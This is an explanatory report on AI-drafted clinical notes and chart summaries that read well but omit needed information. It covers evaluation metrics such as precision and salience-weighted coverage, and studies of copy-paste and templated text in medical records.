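# Detecting fluent but empty AI summaries and clinical notes

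## What a fluent but empty summary is

A clinical note records what a patient reported during a visit, what the clinician found, how the clinician interprets it and what happens next. A chart summary condenses many such notes for someone who has no time to read them all. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, now draft both. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28% of responding US doctors used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. The same share used it for chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024.

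AI-drafted summaries and clinical notes nearly always read well, but some are fluent but empty, meaning that they lack the information their reader needs from the source. The source is whatever the draft stands in for, such as a conversation, its transcript or a patient's record. Emptiness is hard to test for because every sentence in an empty note can be true, so someone checking it line by line would find nothing to correct.

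### How the software turns a source into a text

An ambient AI scribe is software that listens to a clinical visit and drafts the note for a clinician to review and sign. It can also write letters, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, divides the process into five steps. A microphone picks up the conversation. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that shows who spoke. An LLM drafts a note from the transcript and, in some products, the patient's existing record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft. The approved version then goes into the record.

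Information can be lost or changed before the LLM receives the transcript. In one test that O'Kane and colleagues describe, a speech recognition system turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into a minimum of ten minutes. Drafting the note carries a different risk. A transcript only has to match what people said, but writing a note requires judging what is clinically relevant and what a reader can safely do without, and a model that judges this badly will still write good sentences.

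A chart summarizer works from existing notes rather than speech. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, tested one built into the company Epic's record system at UC San Diego Health. A physician picked notes from the patient's list, and the software sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4 to summarize, using the same fixed prompt for every department. Input and output together were limited to 8,192 tokens (the word fragments used to measure text for such models), and one physician complained that this left room for only two notes. The model dated from March 2023 and newer ones accept far longer inputs, so that limit may not last. The fixed prompt may be harder to fix, since emergency physicians and primary care doctors look for different things in a chart.

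Ten physicians left written comments on 147 of these summaries. Most liked the tool, but the comments included 46 complaints of missing information and 5 of hallucinated or erroneous information. One summary omitted that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note given to the summarizer. The complaint counts do not give an error rate, and they exclude any gaps that no physician noticed.

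Other people then act on the text. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) points out that notes guide handoffs between clinicians, billing codes and later decisions about care, and that they form part of the medicolegal record. Unlike the clinician who signs a scribe's draft, most later readers were not in the room, and the note may be the only account of the visit they get.

### Why good prose is weak evidence of content

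Clear writing used to take effort, so readers could treat it as a rough sign that the author had thought about the subject. LLMs have removed almost all of that effort. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a detector for AI-assisted writing over the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, then tested whether recent papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed venue. They were among papers with no sign of LLM help, but among LLM-assisted papers, more complex prose went with lower odds of publication. The study is observational, the detector makes mistakes, and research papers are not clinical notes, but LLMs make polished prose easy to produce outside science too.

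*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024), a method for scoring summaries with an LLM, leaves fluency out of its criteria on the grounds that modern models typically write fluently. If all the summaries being compared are fluent, fluency can't help anyone choose between them.

Ratings of clinical notes show a similar gap between form and content. O'Kane and colleagues found that AI notes scored higher for organization and readability than for accuracy, and that average ratings did not reliably track clinical safety. Human-written notes can have the same problem. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* reports on 49 recorded visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. The notes left out most of the issues patients had raised. Yet every item the reviewers assessed on the PDQI-9, a nine-item rating scale for clinical notes, scored above 4 out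 of 5, except thoroughness.

The usual safeguard is that a clinician reads the draft before signing it. This works better for false statements than for missing ones, because an omission leaves no text to inspect (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). A clinician can simply delete a wrong sentence, but to correct an omission, according to *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), they have to notice it and then reconstruct the details from memory, which is much of the work the scribe was supposed to remove. Ekstrom also worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, but regards its effect on AI-drafted notes as an open question.

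### Four ways a note can lack substance

A note may repeat old text. Hospital doctors often build today's note by pasting parts of earlier ones, and a summarizer that works from such a chart takes the pasted text as its source. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) describes an intensive care note with the words "No new imaging", copied from a note written two days earlier, although the patient had undergone two radiographic studies in the previous 24 hours. Whether that sentence counts as faithful depends on the source, because the old note supports it and the radiology reports contradict it.

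Generic text is harder to fault. An invented example is "Patient seen, concerns addressed, plan discussed, to return if symptoms worsen", which most people who have read a medical record will recognize. Templates, which insert ready-made wording or stored data into a note, make such sentences easy to produce. A quick test is whether the sentence would be just as true in another patient's chart. If so, it probably tells the reader little about this patient. The test has exceptions. For example, "no known drug allergies" is true of many people, but it still matters if somebody asked about allergies.

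Other notes are specific enough but leave out important facts or reasoning. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, describes a clinician who told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The scribe's note included the resulting advice but no diagnosis. A later reader would know what the patient was supposed to do but not why, and could not easily tell whether the advice still made sense if the symptoms changed.

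Finally, a note can record acts that never took place. Fox and colleagues found physical examinations written up for telephone consultations, where no examination was possible. In another case, the note listed a heart tracing as done in clinic that day when the clinician still had to arrange it. In a third, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, but the note said the current clinician had given that advice. Such text looks full but is empty because the events it describes did not happen. It may do more harm than a blank space, since a reader who believes someone has already examined the patient has less reason to do it again.

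This problem predates AI. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) reports that observers who followed emergency physicians in training could corroborate only 53.2% of the body systems that the physicians' notes listed as examined.

A checker who compares each sentence with the transcript should catch the invented examination, and one who also has the latest results should catch the outdated line about imaging. Neither comparison would expose the generic note or the missing diagnosis, because every sentence in those notes may be true.

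### Short is not the same as empty

A good note should still leave out most of the conversation. In a 2015 policy paper, the American College of Physicians made "concise, history-rich notes" the primary goal of electronic documentation. *State of the Note summit outlines changes for E/M coding* (I.M. Matters, 2021) reports summit participants' advice that the primary care note focus first on pertinent details that other clinicians could use.

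How short a text can be depends on what it is for. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* describes a blinded comparison in which an LLM's one-line patient summaries scored higher than physicians' own for accuracy, completeness and clinical usefulness. The comparison used past cases and did not test the summaries in a working department, but it suggests that a single line can be complete for its purpose.

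Brevity can also hide missing information. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compares 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital, which clinicians scored without knowing who or what had written them. The LLM's summaries had a median of 4.5 out of 5 for completeness and 5 for conciseness, while the physicians' had 5 for completeness and 4.5 for conciseness. Correctness was about equal. Both sets had a median total of 14 out of 15, so the total alone doesn't show that the LLM's summaries were more concise but less complete.

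An automatic measure can make the opposite mistake and penalize a summary for omitting details that it should omit. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a text-comparison model whose training rewarded near-complete retention of facts. Its developers tested it on 1,600 summaries of news articles, which are meant to leave things out. The correlation between the model's similarity scores and experts' ratings of factual consistency was 0.02, down from 0.21 for the model they had started with. Omissions must therefore be judged against the part of the source that the reader needs, rather than the whole source.

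### Precision, coverage and weights

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports what a summary contains. A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the source does not support. An omission is information in the source that belongs in the summary but is missing from it. Leaving out small talk about parking is not an omission, because it doesn't belong in the summary, and neither is leaving out a symptom that nobody mentioned, because it isn't in the source.

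To put numbers on this, an evaluator splits the note into separate claims, each small enough to be true or false on its own. Factual precision is the share of those claims that the evaluator can verify:

Precision = verified claims ÷ all claims in the note

Precision measures faithfulness when the evaluator checks claims against the source. Checking them against outside evidence, such as an encyclopedia, does not measure faithfulness, because a statement can be true in general but have no basis in the visit.

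Precision starts from the note, so a fact that is missing from the note never enters the sum. Coverage starts from the source. The evaluator lists the relevant facts there and counts how many of them the note contains:

Coverage = listed facts found in the note ÷ all listed facts

Song and colleagues call this completeness, and other researchers call it recall. It treats a flu vaccination and a suspected heart attack alike. Salience is how much a fact matters to the summary's reader, and an evaluator can build it in by giving each fact a weight:

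Salience-weighted coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of fact i, and cᵢ is 1 if the note contains that fact and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) uses a formula of this form to score long answers from LLMs.

Published hallucination and omission rates can be confusing to compare because they have different denominators. O'Kane and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and an omission rate of 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. A transcript usually has many more sentences than the note, so the gap in raw numbers was probably wider than these percentages suggest. Hallucinations were more often serious. If nobody had corrected them, 44% of the hallucinated sentences could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

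### Three notes on one visit

An invented example shows how the measures work. A 68-year-old woman sees her doctor, and the visit yields eight facts worth recording. Three are critical and have a weight of 3 each: she has new chest tightness on the stairs, her doctor suspects angina, and she is urgently referred to cardiology. Five are minor and have a weight of 1 each: her knee is stiff in the mornings, she takes vitamin D, she had her flu vaccination last month, she walks every day, and her next routine blood test is in spring. The total weight is 3 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 14.

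Note A contains six true statements, covering the three critical facts and three of the minor ones. Note B contains ten true statements. Two cover the vitamin D and the flu vaccination, and the other eight are trivial, such as "the patient attended today" and "the doctor listened to her concerns". Note C covers all eight facts and adds two invented ones, a penicillin allergy and an abdominal examination.

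| | Note A | Note B | Note C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | 6/6 = 1.0 | 10/10 = 1.0 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Coverage | 6/8 = 0.75 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 8/8 = 1.0 |
| Salience-weighted coverage | 12/14 = 0.86 | 2/14 = 0.14 | 14/14 = 1.0 |

A and B both get a perfect precision score, although a cardiologist could use A and would learn nothing from B. Precision also ranks B above C. Coverage separates A from B easily, and the weights widen the gap. But coverage alone ranks C first, despite its false allergy, because the formula has no penalty for invented facts.

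Song and colleagues also measure conciseness, the share of a summary's sentences that match a listed fact. A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.2, so this measure detects the padding in B. But it can't replace coverage, because without its eight trivial sentences, B would score 1.0 for both precision and conciseness and still omit the chest tightness.

Precision and coverage can be combined into a single score. Jafari and colleagues use the harmonic mean, an average that drops sharply if either figure is low. Applied to precision and weighted coverage, it gives A 0.92, C 0.89 and B 0.25. This ranking looks sensible, but the order of A and C is fragile. Removing one invention from C raises its score to 0.94, above A's. That score is the same whether the remaining invention is the examination or the allergy, although which one remains could matter a good deal to the patient.

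*MAD-Fact* (2025) partly addresses this by weighting the claims in the precision formula too. If C's two invented claims each have a weight of 3, its weighted precision is 14/20, or 0.70. If they each have a weight of 1, it is 14/16, or 0.88. The precision of note B stays at 1.0 whatever the weights, since nothing in it is false.

### Where the list of facts comes from

In the example, the eight facts and their weights were given. In practice, an evaluator has to obtain them, and there are two common ways to do this.

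Reference-based evaluation compares the summary with a reference, usually one that a person wrote for the same source. For a scribe, the natural reference is the clinician's own note of the visit. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* explains that a fact in the clinician's note may be missing from the AI's either because the model dropped it or because it was never in the recording, for instance when the clinician saw something and did not say it aloud. Only the first is the model's omission. The reference may also have gaps. If a clinician left out most of what the patient raised, as happened in the Veterans Affairs visits, an AI note that leaves out the same things will score well.

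Older reference-based measures such as ROUGE count the words and phrases that a summary shares with the reference. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such measures could distinguish a partial summary from a complete one. It rebuilt summaries of scientific papers one sentence at a time. A sound measure should have risen with each added sentence, giving a correlation near +1. The word-overlap measures gave correlations between −0.56 and −0.65. They tended to score partial summaries above complete ones, probably because of how they adjust for length.

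In reference-free evaluation, a person or an LLM checks the note's claims against the transcript or chart. To measure coverage, the evaluator also lists the facts the note should contain. Song and colleagues can use an LLM to extract these "key facts" but think people are best suited to the job because they understand the priorities of a field such as medicine. Jafari and colleagues have an LLM rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic, then combine the two ratings into the fact's weight.

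Either way, the weights depend on who will read the summary. Cachola and colleagues use a paper on mRNA vaccines as an example. A researcher needs the methods and statistics, while a family physician needs the contraindications and advice for patients. In the invented visit, a physiotherapist might reasonably give the stiff knee a 3. A coverage score therefore means little unless the evaluator states whose needs it reflects.

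Reference-free evaluation also requires that the source still exists. O'Kane and colleagues report that scribe products differ in how long they keep recordings and transcripts, and that automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but an auditor who later suspects a gap in a note may have only the clinician's and patient's memories to check it against.

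## Copied text in intensive care notes

Hospital notes are easier to audit than a scribe's notes, because a scribe's recording may be gone by the time anyone questions the note. A hospital chart keeps much of what the note should reflect: the orders doctors signed, the drugs nurses gave, the laboratory values and the radiology reports. Grattan and colleagues used these records to check copied text in notes from a medical intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. Most of the notes contained errors, but longer notes did not contain more of them, and the amount of copying predicted only the least common type of error.

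### How much of a note its author writes

The unit's Epic record system logs the origin of every character in a note. Grattan and colleagues sorted the text into three groups: copied text, which the note's writer pasted from elsewhere in the chart; templated text, which the system inserted automatically; and direct text, which the writer typed or dictated. They analyzed 60,127 daily progress notes written from 2017 to 2022 by residents (doctors training in a specialty) and the attending physicians who supervise them.

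The residents' notes had a median length of 10,690 characters, or about three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day. Over the whole period 50% of their text was copied, 34% templated and 16% direct, but the mix changed a good deal:

| Residents' notes | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Median length (characters) | 9,196 | 11,092 |
| Copied | 42% | 56% |
| Templated | 36% | 33% |
| Direct | 18% | 9% |

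The published shares, which don't quite add up to 100%, imply that the typical note grew by about 1,900 characters while the part its author wrote shrank from roughly 1,650 characters to 1,000. Attending physicians wrote much shorter notes, and their copied share did not change.

Much larger studies also found a lot of repetition, which suggests that the problem isn't peculiar to one unit. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) compared 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system with earlier notes on the same patients. It found that 50.1% of the words repeated earlier text, and that nearly half of the repeated text came from a different author. The repeated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Some of that rise may be an artifact, since the collection starts in 2015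 and the first notes in it had little earlier text to match.

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) avoided most of this problem by comparing each note only with the same author's previous note on the patient. It covered outpatient clinics at an academic medical center, also in Portland. Between 2009 and 2018, the median note grew from 401 words to 642, and the median share of text that matched the previous note rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

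### What one reviewer found in the copied text

To check whether the copied text was accurate, Grattan and colleagues randomly sampled 180 notes written by residents in 2022, 15 from each month. They excluded seven because the patient had left the unit that day, leaving 173. The reviewer masked everything except the copied text and compared it with the orders, drug records, test results and specialists' recommendations in the chart. The reviewer counted an error wherever the copied text didn't match the chart's record of the 24 hours before the author last edited the note.

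| Error | Meaning | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The chart shows an action that the note leaves out | The patient has an active order for the antibiotic ampicillin, but it is not in the plan | 320 (61%) |
| Commission | The note describes a different action from the one in the chart | The note lists quetiapine as on hold, but the patient is still receiving it | 143 (28%) |
| Temporal | The statement described an earlier situation that has since changed | The note has dobutamine, a heart drug, stopping after an improvement, but the patient got worse and doctors restarted it | 58 (11%) |

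There were 521 errors in 149 notes, or 86% of the sample. Of these errors, 450 were in the assessment and plan, where doctors interpret the findings and set out what to do next. Every note had copied text in that part. In 10% of notes, the whole physical examination was copied from another author, so the person who signed the note may not have examined the patient.

The high share of omissions fits the problem of fluent but empty notes. For example, if a doctor orders an antibiotic overnight, a plan pasted from yesterday's note will omit it but still read like a finished plan.

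The reviewer checked only copied text, so the study has no error rate for typed text to compare with these figures. A resident who typed the plan from scratch might have forgotten the ampicillin too. There was only one reviewer, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. The masking may also have inflated the number of omissions, because an order the resident typed that morning could have counted as missing if the mask stayed on.

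Other features of the method lower the error count. For example, the reviewer could not verify what patients said about their symptoms because the chart had nothing to check it against. The study also did not grade errors by harm, so a missing antibiotic counts the same as a missing item on a routine safety checklist, and 86 of the errors were in that checklist.

*From Sentiment to Signal*, a review of AI in critical care, cites a lower figure from a different audit, in which 58% of hospital residents' notes with copied text contained errors. The two audits may not have counted errors in the same way, so it is hard to say whether the Portland unit's notes were worse or its reviewer was stricter.

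### More copying did not mean more errors

The sample gave little evidence that copying produces errors. Omissions and commissions did not rise with the share of copied text. The total number of errors was unrelated to the length of the note, even though longer notes had a higher copied share in the full set of residents' notes. The total was also unrelated to how long the patient had been in the hospital.

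Only temporal errors rose with the share of copied text, with a Spearman's rank correlation of ρ = 0.22. This statistic is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Its square is about 0.05, so the copied share accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in how the notes rank on temporal errors. These errors also rose slightly with the number of days the patient had already spent in the hospital (ρ = 0.15), as one would expect if old statements accumulate.

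The lack of correlation between copied text and errors is surprising. The reviewer read only copied text, so a note with more of it offered more places to find a wrong statement. That alone should have raised the correlation, at least for errors of commission.

One possible explanation is that the notes varied too little in how much copied text they contained. Every note had some, and in the middle half of notes the share was between 42% and 67%, so there were few lightly copied notes for comparison. Another is that the error categories overlap. The study counted the "No new imaging" line as a commission, although it looks like a statement that had gone out of date. If other commissions were also outdated text, the study may understate the link between copying and outdated statements.

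The share of copied text is a poor way to choose which notes to audit. When 86% of notes have at least one error, picking the most heavily copied ones can't improve much on picking at random.

### How to measure duplication

Part of the difficulty is that "duplication" refers to several different measurements.

**Origin logs** record where text came from while the author is writing. When a resident pastes a paragraph, the system tags its characters as copied, and an analyst later divides the number of tagged characters by the total to get the copied share of the note. This method requires software that keeps such a log, and Epic's log may attribute text to an intermediate author rather than the original one. Copied text is also not necessarily old, since a radiology report pasted an hour after the scan counts as copied.

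Text comparison can detect copying using only the notes. Steinkamp and colleagues moved a ten-word window through each note, one word at a time. If the same sequence appeared earlier in the patient's record, they marked all ten words as duplicated. They then divided the number of marked words by the total number of words. Ten-word matches rarely happen by chance, but the method misses paraphrases.

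Alignment is more flexible because it looks for matching sequences in two texts while allowing for some missing or changed words. Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad (2013), in *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora*, show why word order matters with two sentences about a patient with abdominal pain and an inflamed gallbladder. The sentences differ only in the position of "acute", which describes the inflammation in one and the pain in the other. They share 100% of their words but align at only 73%. Cohen and colleagues also checked whether alignment detects copying or just similar illnesses. Notes on the same patient overlapped by 29% on average, while notes on different patients overlapped by 2.9%, although all the patients shared a chronic condition.

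Edit distance is a related measure. It is the smallest number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* uses it to measure how much doctors edited draft summaries, with an adjustment for length:

Share edited = character changes ÷ characters in the longer text

Changing "on heparin" to "off heparin" takes two character edits. The longer phrase has 11 characters, so the phrases are 82% identical even though they mean opposite things. In a note of 10,690 characters, the same correction would change the similarity score by about 0.02 percentage points.

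Logs and text comparison can produce very different figures for the same clinics. In Rule and colleagues' data for 2018, 58.8% of the median note's text matched the author's previous note, but according to the logs, only 14.7% of text was copied on average and another 55.9% was templated. A template that inserts the same wording at every visit duplicates text without anyone pasting it.

An origin log could also mark copied text that a comparison with the patient's earlier notes would miss. AHRQ PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, a commentary on a US government patient safety site, discusses a man whose chart contained a gynecologic history, possibly pasted from his wife's record. A comparison with the man's own earlier notes would show this history as new the first time it appeared.

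**New-information detection** looks for what has changed instead of what has stayed the same. Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings*, put each patient's notes in date order and split them into sentences. They removed very common words and reduced variants of a word to one form. Fixed rules handled some cases, so vital signs always counted as new and page headers never counted as relevant. For the rest, they built a simple language model from the patient's earlier notes, which estimates how likely one word is to follow another. In its standard form the estimate is:

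P(b after a) = (times b followed a + 1) ÷ (times a appeared + V)

Here V is the number of different words in the earlier notes, and adding 1 keeps the probability of an unseen pair above zero. Suppose those notes contain 500 different words, with "continue" appearing ten times (four of them before "heparin") and "stop" never appearing. "Continue heparin" then has a probability of 5/510, or about 0.010, and "stop heparin" has a probability of 1/500, or 0.002. Text made of improbable pairs is probably new rather than copied.

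The best version found 87% of the statements that human annotators had marked as new and relevant, but 38% of the statements it flagged had not been marked that way. People also found the task hard. Four medical students had an agreement score of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a resident physician had to settle their disagreements.

### A note that is 75% identical to yesterday's

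None of these methods tests whether a statement is still true. In this invented example, a resident pastes yesterday's eight-line note and updates two lines:

| Yesterday's note | Today's note | Today's chart |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted with pneumonia | Same | Still true |
| Has type 2 diabetes | Same | Still true |
| Penicillin causes a rash | Same | Still true |
| Hip replacement in 2019 | Same | Still true |
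| Daughter is main contact | Same | Still true |
| Continue heparin infusion | Same | Stopped at 2 a.m. after a bleed |
| Temperature 38.9 °C | Temperature 37.6 °C | 37.6 °C |
| Needs 60% oxygen | Needs 40% oxygen | 40% |

Six of the note's eight lines match, so it is 75% identical by line count. Five of those six should match, but a doctor who followed the sixth would continue a blood thinner in a patient who has just bled.

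A second patient could have exactly the same two notes while their heparin is still running as planned. The later note would again be 75% identical to the earlier one, but it would have no errors. Because the text is the same for both patients, comparing the notes alone can't show which patient's note is wrong. The origin log wouldn't necessarily reveal the error either, since it would show no copying if the resident had typed every line from memory and made the same mistake.

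New-information detection could make matters worse. It would highlight the temperature and the oxygen, which are correct, and leave the heparin line unmarked, so a hurried doctor who reads only the highlights would miss the one line that needs attention.

Zhang and colleagues recount a real case in which an admission note included a plan to give a patient heparin to prevent blood clots. Doctors copied the plan for four consecutive days, but nobody ordered the drug. Each copy probably made it look more certain that somebody had ordered it. The patient later returned to the hospital with a clot in the lungs.

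Duplication is more useful for choosing which lines to check than for grading whole notes. An auditor could compare each copied line that mentions a drug, device or test with the current orders. This would catch both heparin errors. Grattan and colleagues knew of no automated way to cross-check such statements against the rest of the chart, so a person had to read the sample.

Even this check would miss most of what their reviewer found. When the plan omits a new ampicillin order, for example, there is no copied line to trace. To find the omission, the auditor has to test coverage by going through the orders and checking that each one is in the note.

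### The case for copying

Five of the six copied lines in the example were right, which is roughly the argument for copying. A penicillin allergy doesn't change overnight, so retyping it every morning only creates chances to get it wrong.

Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025), in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, interviewed 22 clinicians and students at an academic health center about copying text. One faculty member called the tools "a survival mechanism". Interviewees said that copying saved time, kept teams informed and preserved the exact wording of documents such as radiology reports. All of them said that it can add errors, and some admitted forgetting to update what they had pasted. The interviewees had volunteered, so their views may not be typical. Copying may also save less time than users believe. Grattan and colleagues cite studies of outpatient care in which it did not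 help clinicians finish their charts sooner.

Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a rational response to badly designed records. The software requires a separate document for each author and each visit or day, so pasting an important fact into the latest note is the easiest way to keep it visible. Without copying, facts end up scattered. Telephone notes, for example, repeat very little but average only 42 words of new text, so a reader has to open about a dozen to find 500 new words. Steinkamp and colleagues therefore oppose a simple ban on copying and favor shared documents that clinicians can edit, with a version history. That makes sense for stable facts like allergies, though a shared document could still contain an outdated heparin plan if nobody edited it.

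### When a language model reads the chart

A chart summarizer must process all this repeated text, which costs money and fills the model's input. In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) describe TRACE, a tool they built to remove it beforehand. TRACE uses Epic's records of which templates and earlier notes went into each note, then searches the note for matching passages. It also looks for long passages that recur in one patient's chart or across many patients. It deletes all templated text and keeps only the first instance of copied text.

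TRACE removed 47.3% of the text from the charts of 1,000 patients. In separate groups of patients, Cahoon and colleagues tested whether a model could still extract facts such as a patient's other illnesses after TRACE had removed text. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed by less than 0.01. Predictions of outcomes such as readmission were also about as good as before. TRACE removed only 12% to 31% of the text from these groups' notes, so the results support removing that much rather than nearly half.

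The tests did not cover summaries or outdated statements, and Cahoon and colleagues did not directly check how well TRACE identifies copied text, because no reliable reference exists. Keeping only the first copy can also discard accurate information. In the invented example, such a tool would keep yesterday's heparin line and delete today's. This would remove a false confirmation from the model's input, but for the second patient it would remove a true one.

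Looser matching can hide a real change. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety check for medical summaries, counts two sentences as near-duplicates if they share at least 80% of all the different words in the pair. By this rule, 19.9% of the sentences in its hospital notes repeated earlier ones from the same stay. *CARE* suggests that a display could collapse repeats to save reviewers effort. But if a doctor changes "continue" to "stop" in a sentence of ten different words, the two versions share nine of their 11 different words, or 82%, and still count as near-duplicates.

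The closest evidence on whether AI summaries pass on copied errors is indirect. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, added redundant text to the records of 300 hospital stays and had language models summarize each stay. Copied text barely changed the summaries, even when it made up half the record. When AI-written summaries of the earlier notes made up that half instead, an LLM judge rated the accuracy of the resulting summaries 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied snippets. This is a modest difference, about half as large as the variation between repeated runs of the same model. The experiment measured the overall quality of the summaries and did not track whether outdated statements in the copied text appeared in them.

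In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues inserted a diagnosis that was absent from the record into a single note, worded as a possibility. The main model repeated it in its summaries in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Other models' rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The usual quality scores hardly changed. The test was imperfect, because a clinician who reviewed 24 of the inserted diagnoses thought only 14 were unsupported. But seven of those 14 appeared in the summaries, and the clinician judged that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

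AI scribes can also repeat errors from their source. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that in simulated visits with an interpreter, one product carried 11 of 20 interpreting errors into its notes and another carried 12.

AI drafting may also make copied text harder to count. When a model rewrites an old statement in new words, a ten-word match will often miss it. A model could reword the heparin line in each day's note, leaving the duplication score close to zero. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, found copied content in 9.4% of emergency notes drafted with an AI scribe and 18.3% of other notes. Clinicians chose when to use the scribe, and the study did not assess accuracy, so the lower rate does not establish that the notes were better.

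## Templated notes compared with what happened at the visit

A hospital chart can usually show whether a patient is still getting heparin, because nurses record the doses, but often the only evidence that a doctor listened to the patient's lungs is a sentence in the note, which a template may have put there. To check that sentence, an evaluator needs a recording of the visit or an independent observer who was in the room. When researchers recorded emergency doctors in training, they could confirm less than 40% of the questioning about symptoms documented in the notes, by one way of counting.

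### How a template fills in a normal examination

Many notes contain a review of systems, a checklist of symptoms grouped by part of the body, such as the heart, the skin or the digestive tract. The physical examination section is organized similarly. Most findings are normal for most patients, so both sections suit templates. The clinician uses one click or a short typed command (a macro) to insert a paragraph that lists every symptom as absent and every organ as normal, then edits whatever doesn't apply.

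With a template like this, a doctor has to delete each thing they did not do, instead of typing each thing they did as they would on a blank page. If they forget, the note will appear to record a complete examination, even if they checked only two body systems instead of ten.

Templates save work. In January 2004, a hospital medicine service in Lee County, Florida, introduced one partly so that its doctors could stop writing "lungs are clear to auscultation" (normal through a stethoscope) for every patient. The service explained in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that it wanted them to spend the time on more individual information. Payment rules also encouraged long lists. Berdahl and colleagues trace this to 1995, when the US agency that runs Medicare began tying payment to what doctors documented. The agency planned to change those requirements for office visits from 2021.

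The record system described in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* has templates that insert generic text, such as examination findings, and others that insert lists from the patient's record, such as medications and allergies. An auditor can check the lists against the record, but the generic text has no source there.

### Forty-nine filmed visits

In the Veterans Affairs study, researchers filmed 49 visits to 11 primary care clinicians at five Midwestern clinics. They transcribed the audio word for word and looked for the symptoms, topics and decisions in each transcript. Two of five reviewers then independently compared each transcript with the clinician's note. The reviewers' backgrounds ranged from anthropology to internal medicine.

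| What the reviewers checked | Notes that passed, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Accurate on issues the patient raised | 31 (63%) |
| Accurate on issues the clinician raised | 21 (43%) |
| Included the patient's biomedical issues | 15 (31%) |
| Included the patient's psychosocial issues | 22 (45%) |
| Included the clinician's biomedical issues | 24 (49%) |
| Included the clinician's psychosocial issues | 45 (92%) |

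Nearly half the notes referred to information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. The researchers think templates probably contributed, but they did not compare notes written with and without templates.

They also conclude that the notes omitted most of the issues patients raised. The published figures don't quite support this, because they count notes rather than issues. A note appears to have failed if it left out even one issue, so a note that covered five of six issues would count the same as one that covered none. Incomplete notes were clearly common, but the share of issues omitted could be much smaller than the share of notes that failed.

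The striking gap in psychosocial issues, such as trouble affording food, may arise because clinicians miss hints from patients or think the problem is someone else's job. The researchers also suggest that relying heavily on a template could discourage clinicians from recording anything the template has no place for. Part of the gap may come from the counting, since the denominator is always 49 even though some clinicians may not have raised any psychosocial issue.

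Most of the notes had the right structure, with 45 ending in an assessment and plan and 43 giving at least a tentative diagnosis. But only one note gave the status or severity of every problem, and 19 gave it for none. Those 19 might tell a reader that a patient has diabetes but not whether it is under control.

### High ratings beside frequent errors

The same reviewers rated the notes on seven of the nine PDQI-9 items. They dropped "up-to-date" because they did not have the patient's other recent notes, and "useful" because they found its definition, that the note is "extremely relevant", too ambiguous to apply. Unfortunately, "useful" is probably the item that comes closest to measuring whether a note is empty.

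Thoroughness (3.7 out of 5) and accuracy (4.0) had the lowest average ratings, while internal consistency (4.6) and comprehensibility (4.5) had the highest. The ratings captured the right weaknesses but made them look mild. Accuracy averaged 4.0 even though 28 of the 49 notes did not accurately reflect the issues the clinician had raised. That average might be fair if most of the errors were trivial, but the study did not grade them by seriousness.

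The researchers did not calculate a correlation between ratings and errors, so we don't know whether the notes with the most errors got the lowest scores. The reviewers also had the transcripts. Without the transcripts, a reviewer would have had even less reason to give the same notes a low score.

### Observers in the emergency department

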